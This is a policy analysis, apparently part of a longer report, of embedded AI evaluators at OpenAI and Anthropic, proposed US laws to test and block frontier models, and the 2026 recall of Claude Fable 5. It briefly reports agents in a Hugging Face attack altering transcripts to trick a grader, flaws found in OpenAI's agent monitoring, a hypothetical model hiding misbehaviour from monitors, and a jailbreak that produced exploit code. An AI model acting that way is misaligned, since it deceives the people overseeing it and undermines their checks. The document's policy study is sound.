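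Altman had promised employee-like access in September, but the pilot falls well short of that. The evaluators leave after six weeks and can't use the company's Slack, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. thezvi also notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was a central purpose of embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan. OpenAI says the pilot carries out its commitments under the White House Accord, which may be true, since the accord calls only for an independent external auditor or evaluator. OpenAI describes the pilot as a first phase, so the access could still improve.

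OpenAI's treatment of its own staff may matter as much as the written terms. In October, the company fired three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said it fired them for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders don't have the evidence to settle it.

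Balesni says that in his last week at OpenAI he watched outside auditors bargain over small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why there was any bargaining when Altman had already made a public promise. He also says former colleagues are now afraid to speak and worry that someone will search their personal phones for messages to third parties. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, evaluators won't learn much from employees who are afraid to talk to them.

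### Who picks and pays the evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and either could choose different ones next year. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even when nobody says so. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* quotes her in its account of the negotiations between evaluators and the companies.

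METR has been unusually open about how this affects its work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, from an earlier pilot, explains that METR depends on strong working relationships with companies. METR therefore let participants leave silently and objected only to redactions that met a fairly high bar. It also left out some unflattering claims. None of this involves publishing anything false, so if dependence on the companies distorts what evaluators say, it is more likely to do so through omissions.

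The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much outside evaluators depend on a company's cooperation. METR and Redwood had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, spread over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data, so they would have had less evidence for their conclusions if they had stopped after two days. They also said that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents influenced how they drafted and redacted the report.

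*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* had some independence from OpenAI. METR and Redwood stood by their findings, which were unflattering to OpenAI, and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, the editing had removed nothing important to their conclusions. A reader who commented on the paper argued that nobody should call it independent, because OpenAI could redact the text and refuse access in future. That goes too far, but the commenter is right that OpenAI could punish METR and Redwood for a report it disliked, and they had no comparable leverage over OpenAI.

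Funding is another problem. METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text. Anthropic has discussed pilots with other non-profits that would also use their own funds, but the first embedded evaluator it named was the consulting firm Accenture, which it pays directly. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leads the project, which covers testing models, attacking them to find weaknesses and assessing whether they behave as intended.

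Accenture also makes money from Claude. Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with the firm in December 2025 and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to help other companies adopt Claude. If Faculty publishes an alarming finding, that might hurt a much larger business than the evaluation itself. Evaluators argued in a September open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, and Accenture clearly doesn't meet that standard. It doesn't seem to meet Anthropic's own criteria either. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, these require evaluators to be independent of the developer, for example by holding no shares in it and taking no funding from it.

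Financial auditors have had the same conflict of interest. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing in 2000 and about $27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, Congress banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. The ban meant that auditors would lose less money if a client left, but the conflict remains because companies still pay for their own audits. A similar rule for AI evaluators would exclude Accenture but let Anthropic hire a firm with no other stake in Claude.

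### The fight over publication

Amodei wrote in September that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI soon promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish on 5 October. One of them said Anthropic had changed its position by 8 October, a week before it announced METR's terms.

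Both companies objected to this account. Anthropic said it didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports, only to redact confidential information. But Reuters saw a contract of a kind the companies already use with some evaluators. It can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, so its effect depends on how much the company treats as confidential.

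The companies fear that an evaluator might carry valuable secrets to a rival. They have discussed having employees watch evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR says it can keep secrets, and its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes controls that let its researchers view transcripts only from models they have permission to access and that limit most logins to approved devices. These controls aren't perfect. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its account for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

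Better security wouldn't resolve every dispute, because a trade secret can also be evidence of danger. For example, the same new training method might make a model very capable and teach it to deceive. The company would have a good commercial reason to keep the method secret, even though the public would have good reason to want to know about it.

More than 200 researchers have signed the open letter, including the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They ask for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. METR added its own terms on 14 October. It wants developers to let evaluators interview staff privately, publish in a timely way, and tell readers about redactions and limits on their access.

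METR's arrangement at Anthropic satisfies much of this. OpenAI's pilot satisfies less, although Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI is not allowed to request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Under either arrangement, the company can still retaliate in the most obvious way, by not inviting the evaluators back.

### Bank examiners have a regulator behind them

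Amodei's comparison with banking, which Anthropic also applied to METR's team, fits the evaluators' daily work well. Bank examiners read internal papers, question managers and get to know the institution over months or years, so they notice things they would miss on an annual visit.

Bank examiners have legal powers that METR's people lack. A bank can't choose its examiners or send them away, and it can't negotiate over scope, because the law entitles them to see its records. The regulator they work for can order the bank to stop a practice, fine it or remove its managers. METR's people have only the rights that Anthropic agreed to give them, and if Anthropic ignores their advice, they can't appeal to anyone with the power to overrule it.

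METR is better placed than bank examiners in one respect, because it can publish its findings. Examiners' findings about individual banks are mostly confidential, and the public may hear of a problem only after the bank has failed. METR also needs to publish, because publicity is the only pressure it can apply.

Legal powers also don't help if nobody uses them. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it collapsed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems. Examiners who spend years in the same building can also come to see things the bank's way, which is one form of regulatory capture, where a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. Krell mentions staff rotation as one of the things big banks get and Anthropic doesn't. Rotation would be hard with only six people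 from one organisation.

### Licensed private overseers

*Regulatory Markets*, a 2023 paper by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposes a regulatory market that would give private evaluators state backing without requiring the government to do all the technical work. The government would set the required results, such as a maximum acceptable level of some risk, and license private regulators that showed they could achieve them. Every developer would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would compete to find better and cheaper methods. The government would check the regulators' work and withdraw the licence of any that failed.

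This would fix several weaknesses of the current arrangements. Every developer would need an overseer, and an overseer that went easy on its clients could lose its licence. The government would need fewer employees who understand frontier models as well as the companies do. The arrangement would also divide power, since private regulators would check the developers but answer to the government.

Developers would still pick and pay their overseers, so they might shop around for a lenient one. Credit rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid them to rate mortgage securities, and many of the top-rated securities later collapsed. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by watching the private regulators closely. That is easier when results are visible, as with car crashes, which a government can count to compare the regulators responsible.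 Since it can't wait for AI catastrophes to find out which overseer was too lenient, it would have to judge the overseers' methods instead, which requires much of the expertise that the scheme was meant to let it do without.

A regulatory market also needs enough qualified regulators. If METR were one of only two or three, the government would hesitate to revoke its licence, because METR's clients might be unable to find another regulator. Hadfield and Clark's idea looks more useful in a few years, if the evaluation field grows, than as a quick fix for the 2026 agreements.

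### What they had found by December

The clearest evidence that embedding evaluators works comes from a small trial before Amodei's essay. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. They could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI escorted them and did not let its devices leave the building. The researchers found several new weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes.

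Two people found real problems in three weeks, which suggests that access is worth pushing for even when the team is tiny. The public learned much less than OpenAI, which received a 61-page report. METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary and couldn't independently reveal what OpenAI had redacted. METR had done similar work on Anthropic's monitoring systems in March and also found several new weaknesses.

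METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report. The first, on 20 October, covered the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions when the stakes are high, and the second, on 5 November, covered AI that automates research. In both, METR audited what Anthropic had written. As of 23 November, METR had not listed any report as the work of its embedded team. Apollo's four months at OpenAI run into 2027, so it is too early to judge either arrangement by its results.

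### When the company disagrees

Embedded evaluators mainly improve outsiders' ability to see what is going on, which is the second of the four questions. The company can still act alone, and nobody new can stop it. The company can also undo the arrangement, which in this case is a weakness.

Suppose METR's team at Anthropic became convinced that a model in training was hiding misbehaviour from its monitors, and advised Anthropic to halt the run. Suppose also that Anthropic's managers looked at the same evidence, thought it was weak, and continued training.

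METR would first argue its case inside the company, which is probably its best chance of success. Anthropic doesn't want a disaster, some of its own researchers might agree with METR, and people who share an office can go through the evidence together. If that failed, METR could publish. Anthropic might remove some details, and METR could object to that too. But a full report can come too late. The summary of the summer pilot at OpenAI appeared ten weeks after the work ended, and in that time a training run could finish and the model could be in use. METR could publish a short warning much sooner, but with less evidence to support it.

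After that, the outcome would depend on whether customers left, the share price fell, or legislators demanded answers. Anthropic could also ignore the criticism and end METR's access, though this would do some damage to its reputation. Outside oversight would be harder still at OpenAI, where an evaluator might not be allowed to look at the run in question, and Transluce couldn't publish anything about a model that OpenAI kept for internal use.

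Something close to this has already happened with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released even though its testers couldn't vouch for it. Better access might have given the testers a clearer answer, but OpenAI would still have decided whether to release the model.

Giving METR a veto would be the wrong way to solve this. Its researchers could be wrong, and a false alarm might delay a company by months and cost it a great deal of money. They are unelected, and courts could not easily review their judgement. They would also become an obvious target for anyone who wanted to control the company. Amodei's June proposal, described in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, would leave testing to outside experts and the decision to a government agency.

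## A federal power to test and block AI models

In December 2026, no US federal law required developers to submit frontier models for testing before release. Amodei had asked for such a law in June, modelled on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. He compared frontier AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which modern economies need but which can kill many people if badly designed. He thought AI might soon be closer to weapons-grade nuclear material and need stricter rules, but he didn't want to write those rules yet.

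### Degrees of federal control

A government can control AI models to very different degrees, from making companies publish information to running the models itself.

| | What the developer must do | Who decides whether the model goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish its safety procedures and report serious incidents | The developer |
| Mandatory testing | Let a government agency or an approved outsider test the model | The developer, after the test |
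| Blocking power | Submit to testing, and stop if the government objects | The developer, unless the government objects |
| Licensing | Get permission before it starts | The government |
| Ownership | Hand the model over, or leave the government to build its own | The government |

Licensing and blocking powers both let an agency stop a model. But if the agency does nothing, a developer that needs a licence has to wait, while one that faces only a blocking power can carry on. A bill backed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would create a licensing system, with permits for advanced AI development, according to The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison*.

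Anthropic's position has moved down this table. In July 2025 it asked only for disclosure, as PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* describes. In June 2026 it also called for mandatory testing and a government power to block releases. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that this went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. In November Amodei proposed extending the blocking power to training and internal use. He hasn't asked for a general licensing system or government ownership.

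### Which companies the June framework covers

Anthropic (2026) set out the details in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published with Amodei's June essay. The duties apply only to developers that meet two conditions.

1. It develops AI models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train.
2. It earns more than $500 million a year from AI (adjusted for inflation), or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

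A FLOP is a floating-point operation, a single calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The total for a training run measures how much computation went into the model. The number 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. A chip that performed a million billion operations per second would need about 317 years to complete 10^25 operations, but ten thousand such chips working together could finish in under twelve days.

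Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, claims that today's frontier models take around 10^27 FLOP, about 100 times Anthropic's threshold of 10^25. It adds that California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26, ten times higher than Anthropic's. If the first figure is right, 10^25 is a poor definition of the frontier. But the rules wouldn't necessarily crush small companies, because they would cover only companies that also meet the financial condition. Anthropic's 2025 proposal had a revenue cutoff of about $100 million, so the June version is more lenient to small companies in that respect.

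The duties concern four risks: biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make any of the other three worse. The framework does not cover fraud, discrimination or job losses. Anthropic wants a government agency to review at least once a year which developers the law covers. It also expects dangerous models to become cheaper to train, and suggests that a threshold based on what a model can do might eventually be better than one based on compute.

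### A covered developer, duty by duty

Suppose a company called Alder trains models with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and earns $3 billion a year from AI, and Congress enacts Anthropic's framework on 1 March.

Alder has to publish a safety framework that explains how it tests for each of the four risks and names the officer responsible. It must follow the framework and certify every year that it has. At least every six months, it also publishes a risk report on the models it offers to customers and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. Alder must hire at least one independent evaluator by 1 September, who can read the unredacted report, use Alder's most capable models and publish a review.

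In October, Alder releases a model that is much better at biology than its earlier ones. It publishes a system card, which summarises the model's abilities and test results. On 3 November, its security staff discover that someone has stolen the model's weights, the numbers produced by training. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers could run the model. The theft is a critical safety incident, so Alder must report it to the agency within 15 days, by 18 November.

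In December, the evaluator concludes that the model could significantly help someone make a biological weapon, despite Alder's safeguards. The agency may fine Alder or bar it from releasing more covered models until it fixes the problem. In extreme cases, it may require Alder to restrict access to the model already in use. The agency could use the same remedies if Alder had failed to publish a required report, hired an evaluator with a conflict of interest, or given the evaluator too little time or access.

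Anthropic doesn't propose an amount for the fines, but it wants them to rise with repeated violations and with the violator's worldwide revenue. It also wants a ban on materially misleading statements about compliance, and protection for employees who report problems.

In this example, the evaluator warns of the danger two months after release. The June framework doesn't require Alder to get an evaluator's approval before releasing a model, whereas an aircraft maker can't sell a new airliner until the FAA has certified the design. The framework is therefore weaker than Amodei's comparison suggests. It could stop Alder's next model but might do little about the one that was stolen.

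Anthropic presents the blocking power as a set of options because it worries about giving an agency too much discretion. Congress could require the agency to go to court for each remedy, with a fast procedure for emergencies. It could also limit the agency to the listed violations, so that officials could not block a model based on their own risk assessment alone. This limit would make it harder for officials to punish a company for political reasons. But if Alder's evaluator missed a danger that government scientists had spotted, the agency would have to find some other violation to block the model.

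The definition of an incident also leaves room for argument. It covers theft of model weights, malicious tampering with them, harm from one of the catastrophic risks, and loss of control that kills or injures someone. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face altered their transcripts to trick a grader, but they injured nobody and did it during a test of hacking, so OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report.

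### The same model at a smaller company

Another imaginary company, Birch, trains a model with the same 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It earns $200 million a year from AI and spends $800 million on research and development. Birch meets the compute condition but not the financial one, so it isn't required to have a safety framework, a risk report or an independent review. This framework also doesn't require Birch to tell the government if someone steals its weights.

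The model is as dangerous at Birch as at Alder, and perhaps more so if Birch has fewer security staff. A company like Birch could plausibly exist, since the Carnegie Endowment's lower estimate for the cost of a frontier system was hundreds of millions of dollars. The financial condition protects start-ups from expensive paperwork and partly addresses the complaint that Amodei wants rules only large companies can afford. But it also means a well-funded newcomer can reach a dangerous level of capability before the law applies to it. A law would also need to count the revenue and spending of parent companies, or a large firm could avoid the rules by training its models in a small subsidiary.

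Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should focus on large developers instead of individual models or their uses. (Dean Ball later joined the White House science office.) They point out that a powerful AI system often combines several models with other software, and that its abilities also depend on how much computing power it has when it runs. A rule based only on how one model was trained can therefore miss much of what makes the system dangerous. Such a rule also goes out of date quickly, and they doubt that an agency could easily keep it current. Similarly, financial and insurance regulators often supervise whole companies because risky products change faster than the rules.

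This approach deals well with the events of summer 2026. A regulator responsible for OpenAI as a company could have looked at how it isolated its agents, even if OpenAI didn't plan to release the model. The regulator could also examine a small but dangerous model that a large developer had trained cheaply on the answers of a bigger one. But the approach wouldn't cover Birch, which isn't a large developer. Anthropic's framework combines the two approaches, and the most direct way to close the gap would be a capability threshold that applied to any company. Somebody would still have to test Birch's model to find out whether it had crossed that threshold.

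### Control of training and internal use

Amodei's November principles would apply to companies at or near the frontier and would take effect earlier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes them in detail. Developers would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model when they begin training it, when they begin using it internally, and when they release it. They would also have to disclose serious incidents publicly, whereas in June Anthropic had asked only for confidential reports to the government.

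Government agencies or government-licensed outsiders would test and audit models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the authorities could stop its release, internal use or training under a defined procedure. Auditors would also simulate cyberattacks to find out how easily someone could steal the model's weights, according to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026). The other principles would require embedded evaluators, a waiting period before a new model may be used to improve its successors, and safety standards that rise with a model's capabilities.

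The safety standards go further than the power to stop a model that poses an unacceptable risk. To use that power, the agency would have to show that a particular model was too dangerous. Under the standards, it would only have to show that the model had passed a certain level of capability and that the developer's safety or security was below the required level. For example, the agency might decide that if a model can break into well-defended networks, its developer must be able to stop foreign intelligence services from stealing its weights. A developer with weaker security could not train or use such a model, even if nobody had tried to steal it. This comes close to licensing the most capable models, although a developer would not need a permit for each one.

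It isn't obvious how an agency could apply the standards to training, because nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do before it exists. The agency could rely on the developer's forecast, which the developer has a reason to keep low, or test copies of the model saved during training. Testing saved copies seems more reliable, but the developer would already have spent a lot of money before a test showed that it had to stop. The developer could reduce that risk by improving its security before training, which is presumably what Amodei wants.

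Control of internal use has a different weakness because outsiders can't easily see how a company uses its own models. A risk assessment before the Hugging Face attack might have reported that the agents were in sandboxes and unable to reach one another, because OpenAI had set up the test that way. Embedded evaluators could check such claims, so this part of Amodei's plan depends on the evaluators having good access.

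Companies can also comply only on paper. thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote a compliance document for California's law alongside its real safety policy, and takes this as evidence that companies will submit one document to satisfy the law and follow another. He supports mandatory testing but wants Amodei to explain how it would be enforced.

OpenAI came closer to Amodei's view in November. Deutscher quotes a post in which Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, say that progress past successive capability thresholds "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". They do not specify in the quoted passage who would judge whether a developer had demonstrated this. In June, OpenAI had wanted the developer to make that judgement.

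### When a missed deadline lets a model through

OpenAI published its plan for a federal law on 2 June, eight days before Anthropic's. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, critiqued OpenAI's plan provision by provision for the Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation. She called Anthropic's framework a "sharply different answer" and planned to examine it next.

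OpenAI proposed that CAISI, the government body that tests AI models, should evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block the release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline for finishing the evaluation, for example because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

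Suppose the deadline were 60 days, and CAISI had four teams that each needed 45 days to evaluate a model. If six models arrived in the same week, the teams would finish four on day 45 and the other two on day 90. Developers could legally release those two after day 60, a month before their evaluations were finished. Developers could make this more likely by submitting models at busy times or answering CAISI's questions slowly.

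Khan points out that the requirement is weakest when CAISI is most overloaded. She suggests matching its funding to the number of models, or giving it a limited extension when it misses a deadline. An extension seems the better default, since no one can budget for every busy month. The extension needs a limit because an agency with no deadline could keep a safe model off the market for a year by neglecting it. OpenAI's concern about this was reasonable, though its solution would leave a large gap.

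A blocking power doesn't remove this problem. Anthropic's framework sets no deadline for the agency's review, but it lets developers release models before the review. A slow agency would have much the same effect under either plan. Congress would have to require testing before release and decide what happens when a test is late.

Khan found other gaps in OpenAI's blueprint. It relies on measurements of recursive self-improvement that nobody has developed, and it doesn't define "severe risk" or "critical safety incident." Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and four years later the government still had not settled on a definition of the incidents companies must report. Anthropic's definition has gaps too, but Congress would at least have a text to amend.

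### What already exists

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump in September. It calls for both internal and external auditors and allows for future regulation, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. Trump has called the approach "self-policing". Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that one company breaking its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

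An executive order in early June had also invited developers to submit models to the government before release. Khan describes this as voluntary too.

The binding rules in the United States are state transparency laws, which give officials no power to stop a model. California's SB 53 is in force and normally gives large developers 15 days to report a critical incident. A violation can cost up to $1 million, which is little for a company that earns billions. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315.

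The European Union has gone further. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, meaning a risk large enough to affect society as a whole. The developer must test such a model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

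The EU therefore has a blocking power much like the one Amodei wanted in June, and it applies to American companies that offer their models in Europe. But the power covers only access to the European market, so if the Commission ordered OpenAI to withdraw a model, OpenAI could still use it in California to build the next one. The Commission also doesn't approve models in advance. Only the United States could impose Amodei's November controls on training on its own territory.

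### Preemption and liability

Preemption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, has become one of the main disputes over any federal bill. According to CSIS, the federal government wants to replace the patchwork of state rules with a single framework that costs companies less to follow. Developers normally release one model for the whole country, so complying with fifty different testing regimes would be expensive, and the strictest state could in effect set the rules for everyone.

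OpenAI's blueprint would write the main requirements of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law, add a role for CAISI, and then prevent states from regulating the same risks. Khan's main worry is timing, because Congress can abolish state rules in a day, but CAISI would need years to develop its tests and hire people to run them. During that time, developers could face fewer binding rules than they do now. She also expects years of lawsuits over which state laws deal with "the same frontier safety risks".

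In its June framework, Anthropic accepted limited preemption if Congress first passed a law at least as strong as the strongest measures the company proposed. Even this could weaken some existing rules. Anthropic's framework allows 15 days to report an incident, while New York allows 72 hours, so a federal law that copied the framework and overrode state reporting rules would give companies five times as long. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that by November, Amodei wanted any federal bill to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. This would keep New York's 72-hour rule. It would also leave companies with some of the patchwork of state laws they complain about, though the burden looks modest while those laws remain so similar.

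Amodei wants AI companies to remain subject to tort law even when they comply with every safety regulation. Tort law lets people claim compensation for harm that someone caused through a lack of reasonable care. If hospital patients died because a company had ignored clear signs that its model would attack medical systems, the company could not defend itself simply by producing a certificate from its evaluator. OpenAI also opposes a blanket exemption from liability, but Khan notes that its blueprint doesn't specify who could sue or what standard of care would apply.

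Liability gives companies a reason to look for dangers that regulations don't cover. It is much less useful against a catastrophe, since a court can't undo one and the company may not have enough money to compensate the victims. Amodei therefore wants both liability and regulation. This seems right, because if a developer misjudges a model's danger despite the threat of a lawsuit, only an order to stop would protect people.

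### Prospects in Washington

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections and will take control in January. By 1 December they had at least 259 seats to the Republicans' 173 in the House, and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Democrats are preparing bills that would require independent testing of advanced AI systems (EconoTimes, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*, 2026).

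Democrats couldn't pass such a law alone with these majorities. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so they would need at least four Republicans. Trump could then veto the bill. If every member voted, overriding the veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

Trump has given little sign that he would sign a law with binding limits. InfoCom reports that he has played down wider concerns about AI and argued that strict rules could slow American progress and let China catch up. He also sees AI as driving the stock market, according to WPXI. He did sign the accord, so he may accept rules that the companies support. But he could more easily defend a testing requirement as good for American industry than he could an order that stopped an American company's training run.

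There is some agreement between Republicans and Democrats. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for mandatory rules on how frontier developers manage risk. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft federal bill in June that includes incident reporting. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until January, hopes the parties can find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

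Public pressure may help less than it appears to. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. But the question combined the two issues, and voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. A member of Congress could respond to those voters with a bill on electricity prices, without regulating frontier models. Democrats also disagree about how to proceed. Senator John Hickenlooper wants a special committee on AI, while some incoming House committee leaders are lobbying against a similar idea because it would take work away from them.

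If Congress passes a law on frontier models before Trump leaves office in January 2029, it will most likely cover testing and incident reporting, perhaps with some preemption of state law in exchange for Republican votes. A power to block releases is less likely, and a power to block training is even less likely. Another serious incident could change this quickly. States may act first, since Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November.

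Even a modest testing law would need a much stronger CAISI. Khan estimates that the Obernolte-Trahan draft implies funding of roughly $100 million a year. Anthropic earned about that much every 27 hours in the first half of 2026. CAISI's greatest needs are experts, whom AI companies can pay far more than it can, and secure facilities for working with classified information about weapons and hacking. Computing power is a smaller problem, because running tests is fairly cheap compared with training a model.

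Many of those experts would have to come from the companies they would regulate, and might hope to return. Khan recommends waiting periods between jobs and rules that bar officials from decisions about former employers. She also argues that government staff could do the assessments themselves because there are only about five frontier developers, which might be quicker than building an industry of licensed evaluators. Evaluators would also not depend on the companies for their income. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and the president can dismiss the department's head, so CAISI's staff would face political pressure.

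## How a government could misuse that power

A power to block dangerous models would sit with officials, who answer to politicians with elections to win. One objection to Amodei's plan is therefore that a check on AI companies could become a way of ruling through them. The argument has four steps:

1. Nobody can define an unacceptable risk exactly, so a blocking power leaves officials some discretion.
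2. Frontier AI is valuable to whoever governs.
3. Officials can therefore trade approval of a model for a company's political loyalty, or for exclusive use of the model.
4. A power that Congress created to restrain companies then helps the government escape its own restraints.

The end point resembles the AI-enabled coups that Davidson and his co-authors describe, in which a few people have sole use of the strongest AI. Congress hasn't created such a power. But in June 2026 the Trump administration used an older law and an informal request to force one leading model off the market and hold another back, which is some evidence of how officials behave.

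### The recall of Fable 5

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could let the government use a model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" received it. The government would also help choose those partners. Classified tests would measure a model's hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models the framework covered. The order states that its section on the framework does not authorise mandatory licensing, and the order creates no rights that anyone could enforce in court.

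CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* interpreted the order as a sign that the administration still had little interest in regulation. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics was less sure. He welcomed the order's rejection of licensing, but warned in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that its review process could become gatekeeping that favours incumbents or gives future administrations too much leverage over developers.

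Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

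Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The concern followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had induced Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tested could write the same code. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in restoring access, so the results are not conclusive.

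The government had serious reasons to worry about these models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that it feared military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and elsewhere would misuse them. The CIA's director compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House first. Without seeing the letter or the evaluation, outsiders can't tell whether the government knew of a danger beyond the one in Amazon's report.

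The legal basis was probably a 2018 export-control law, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The law lets Commerce tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for certain exports. Commerce had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but never to put a product off limits to every foreigner. Kessler said the letter didn't need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

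Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, cooperate on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. He kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed.

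These controls did not legally contradict the executive order, though the left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls them a stark contradiction of it. The order only declined to create a licensing power of its own, and expressly left the departments' existing powers alone. A future president could make the same promise and break it in the same way.

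### Licensing without published standards

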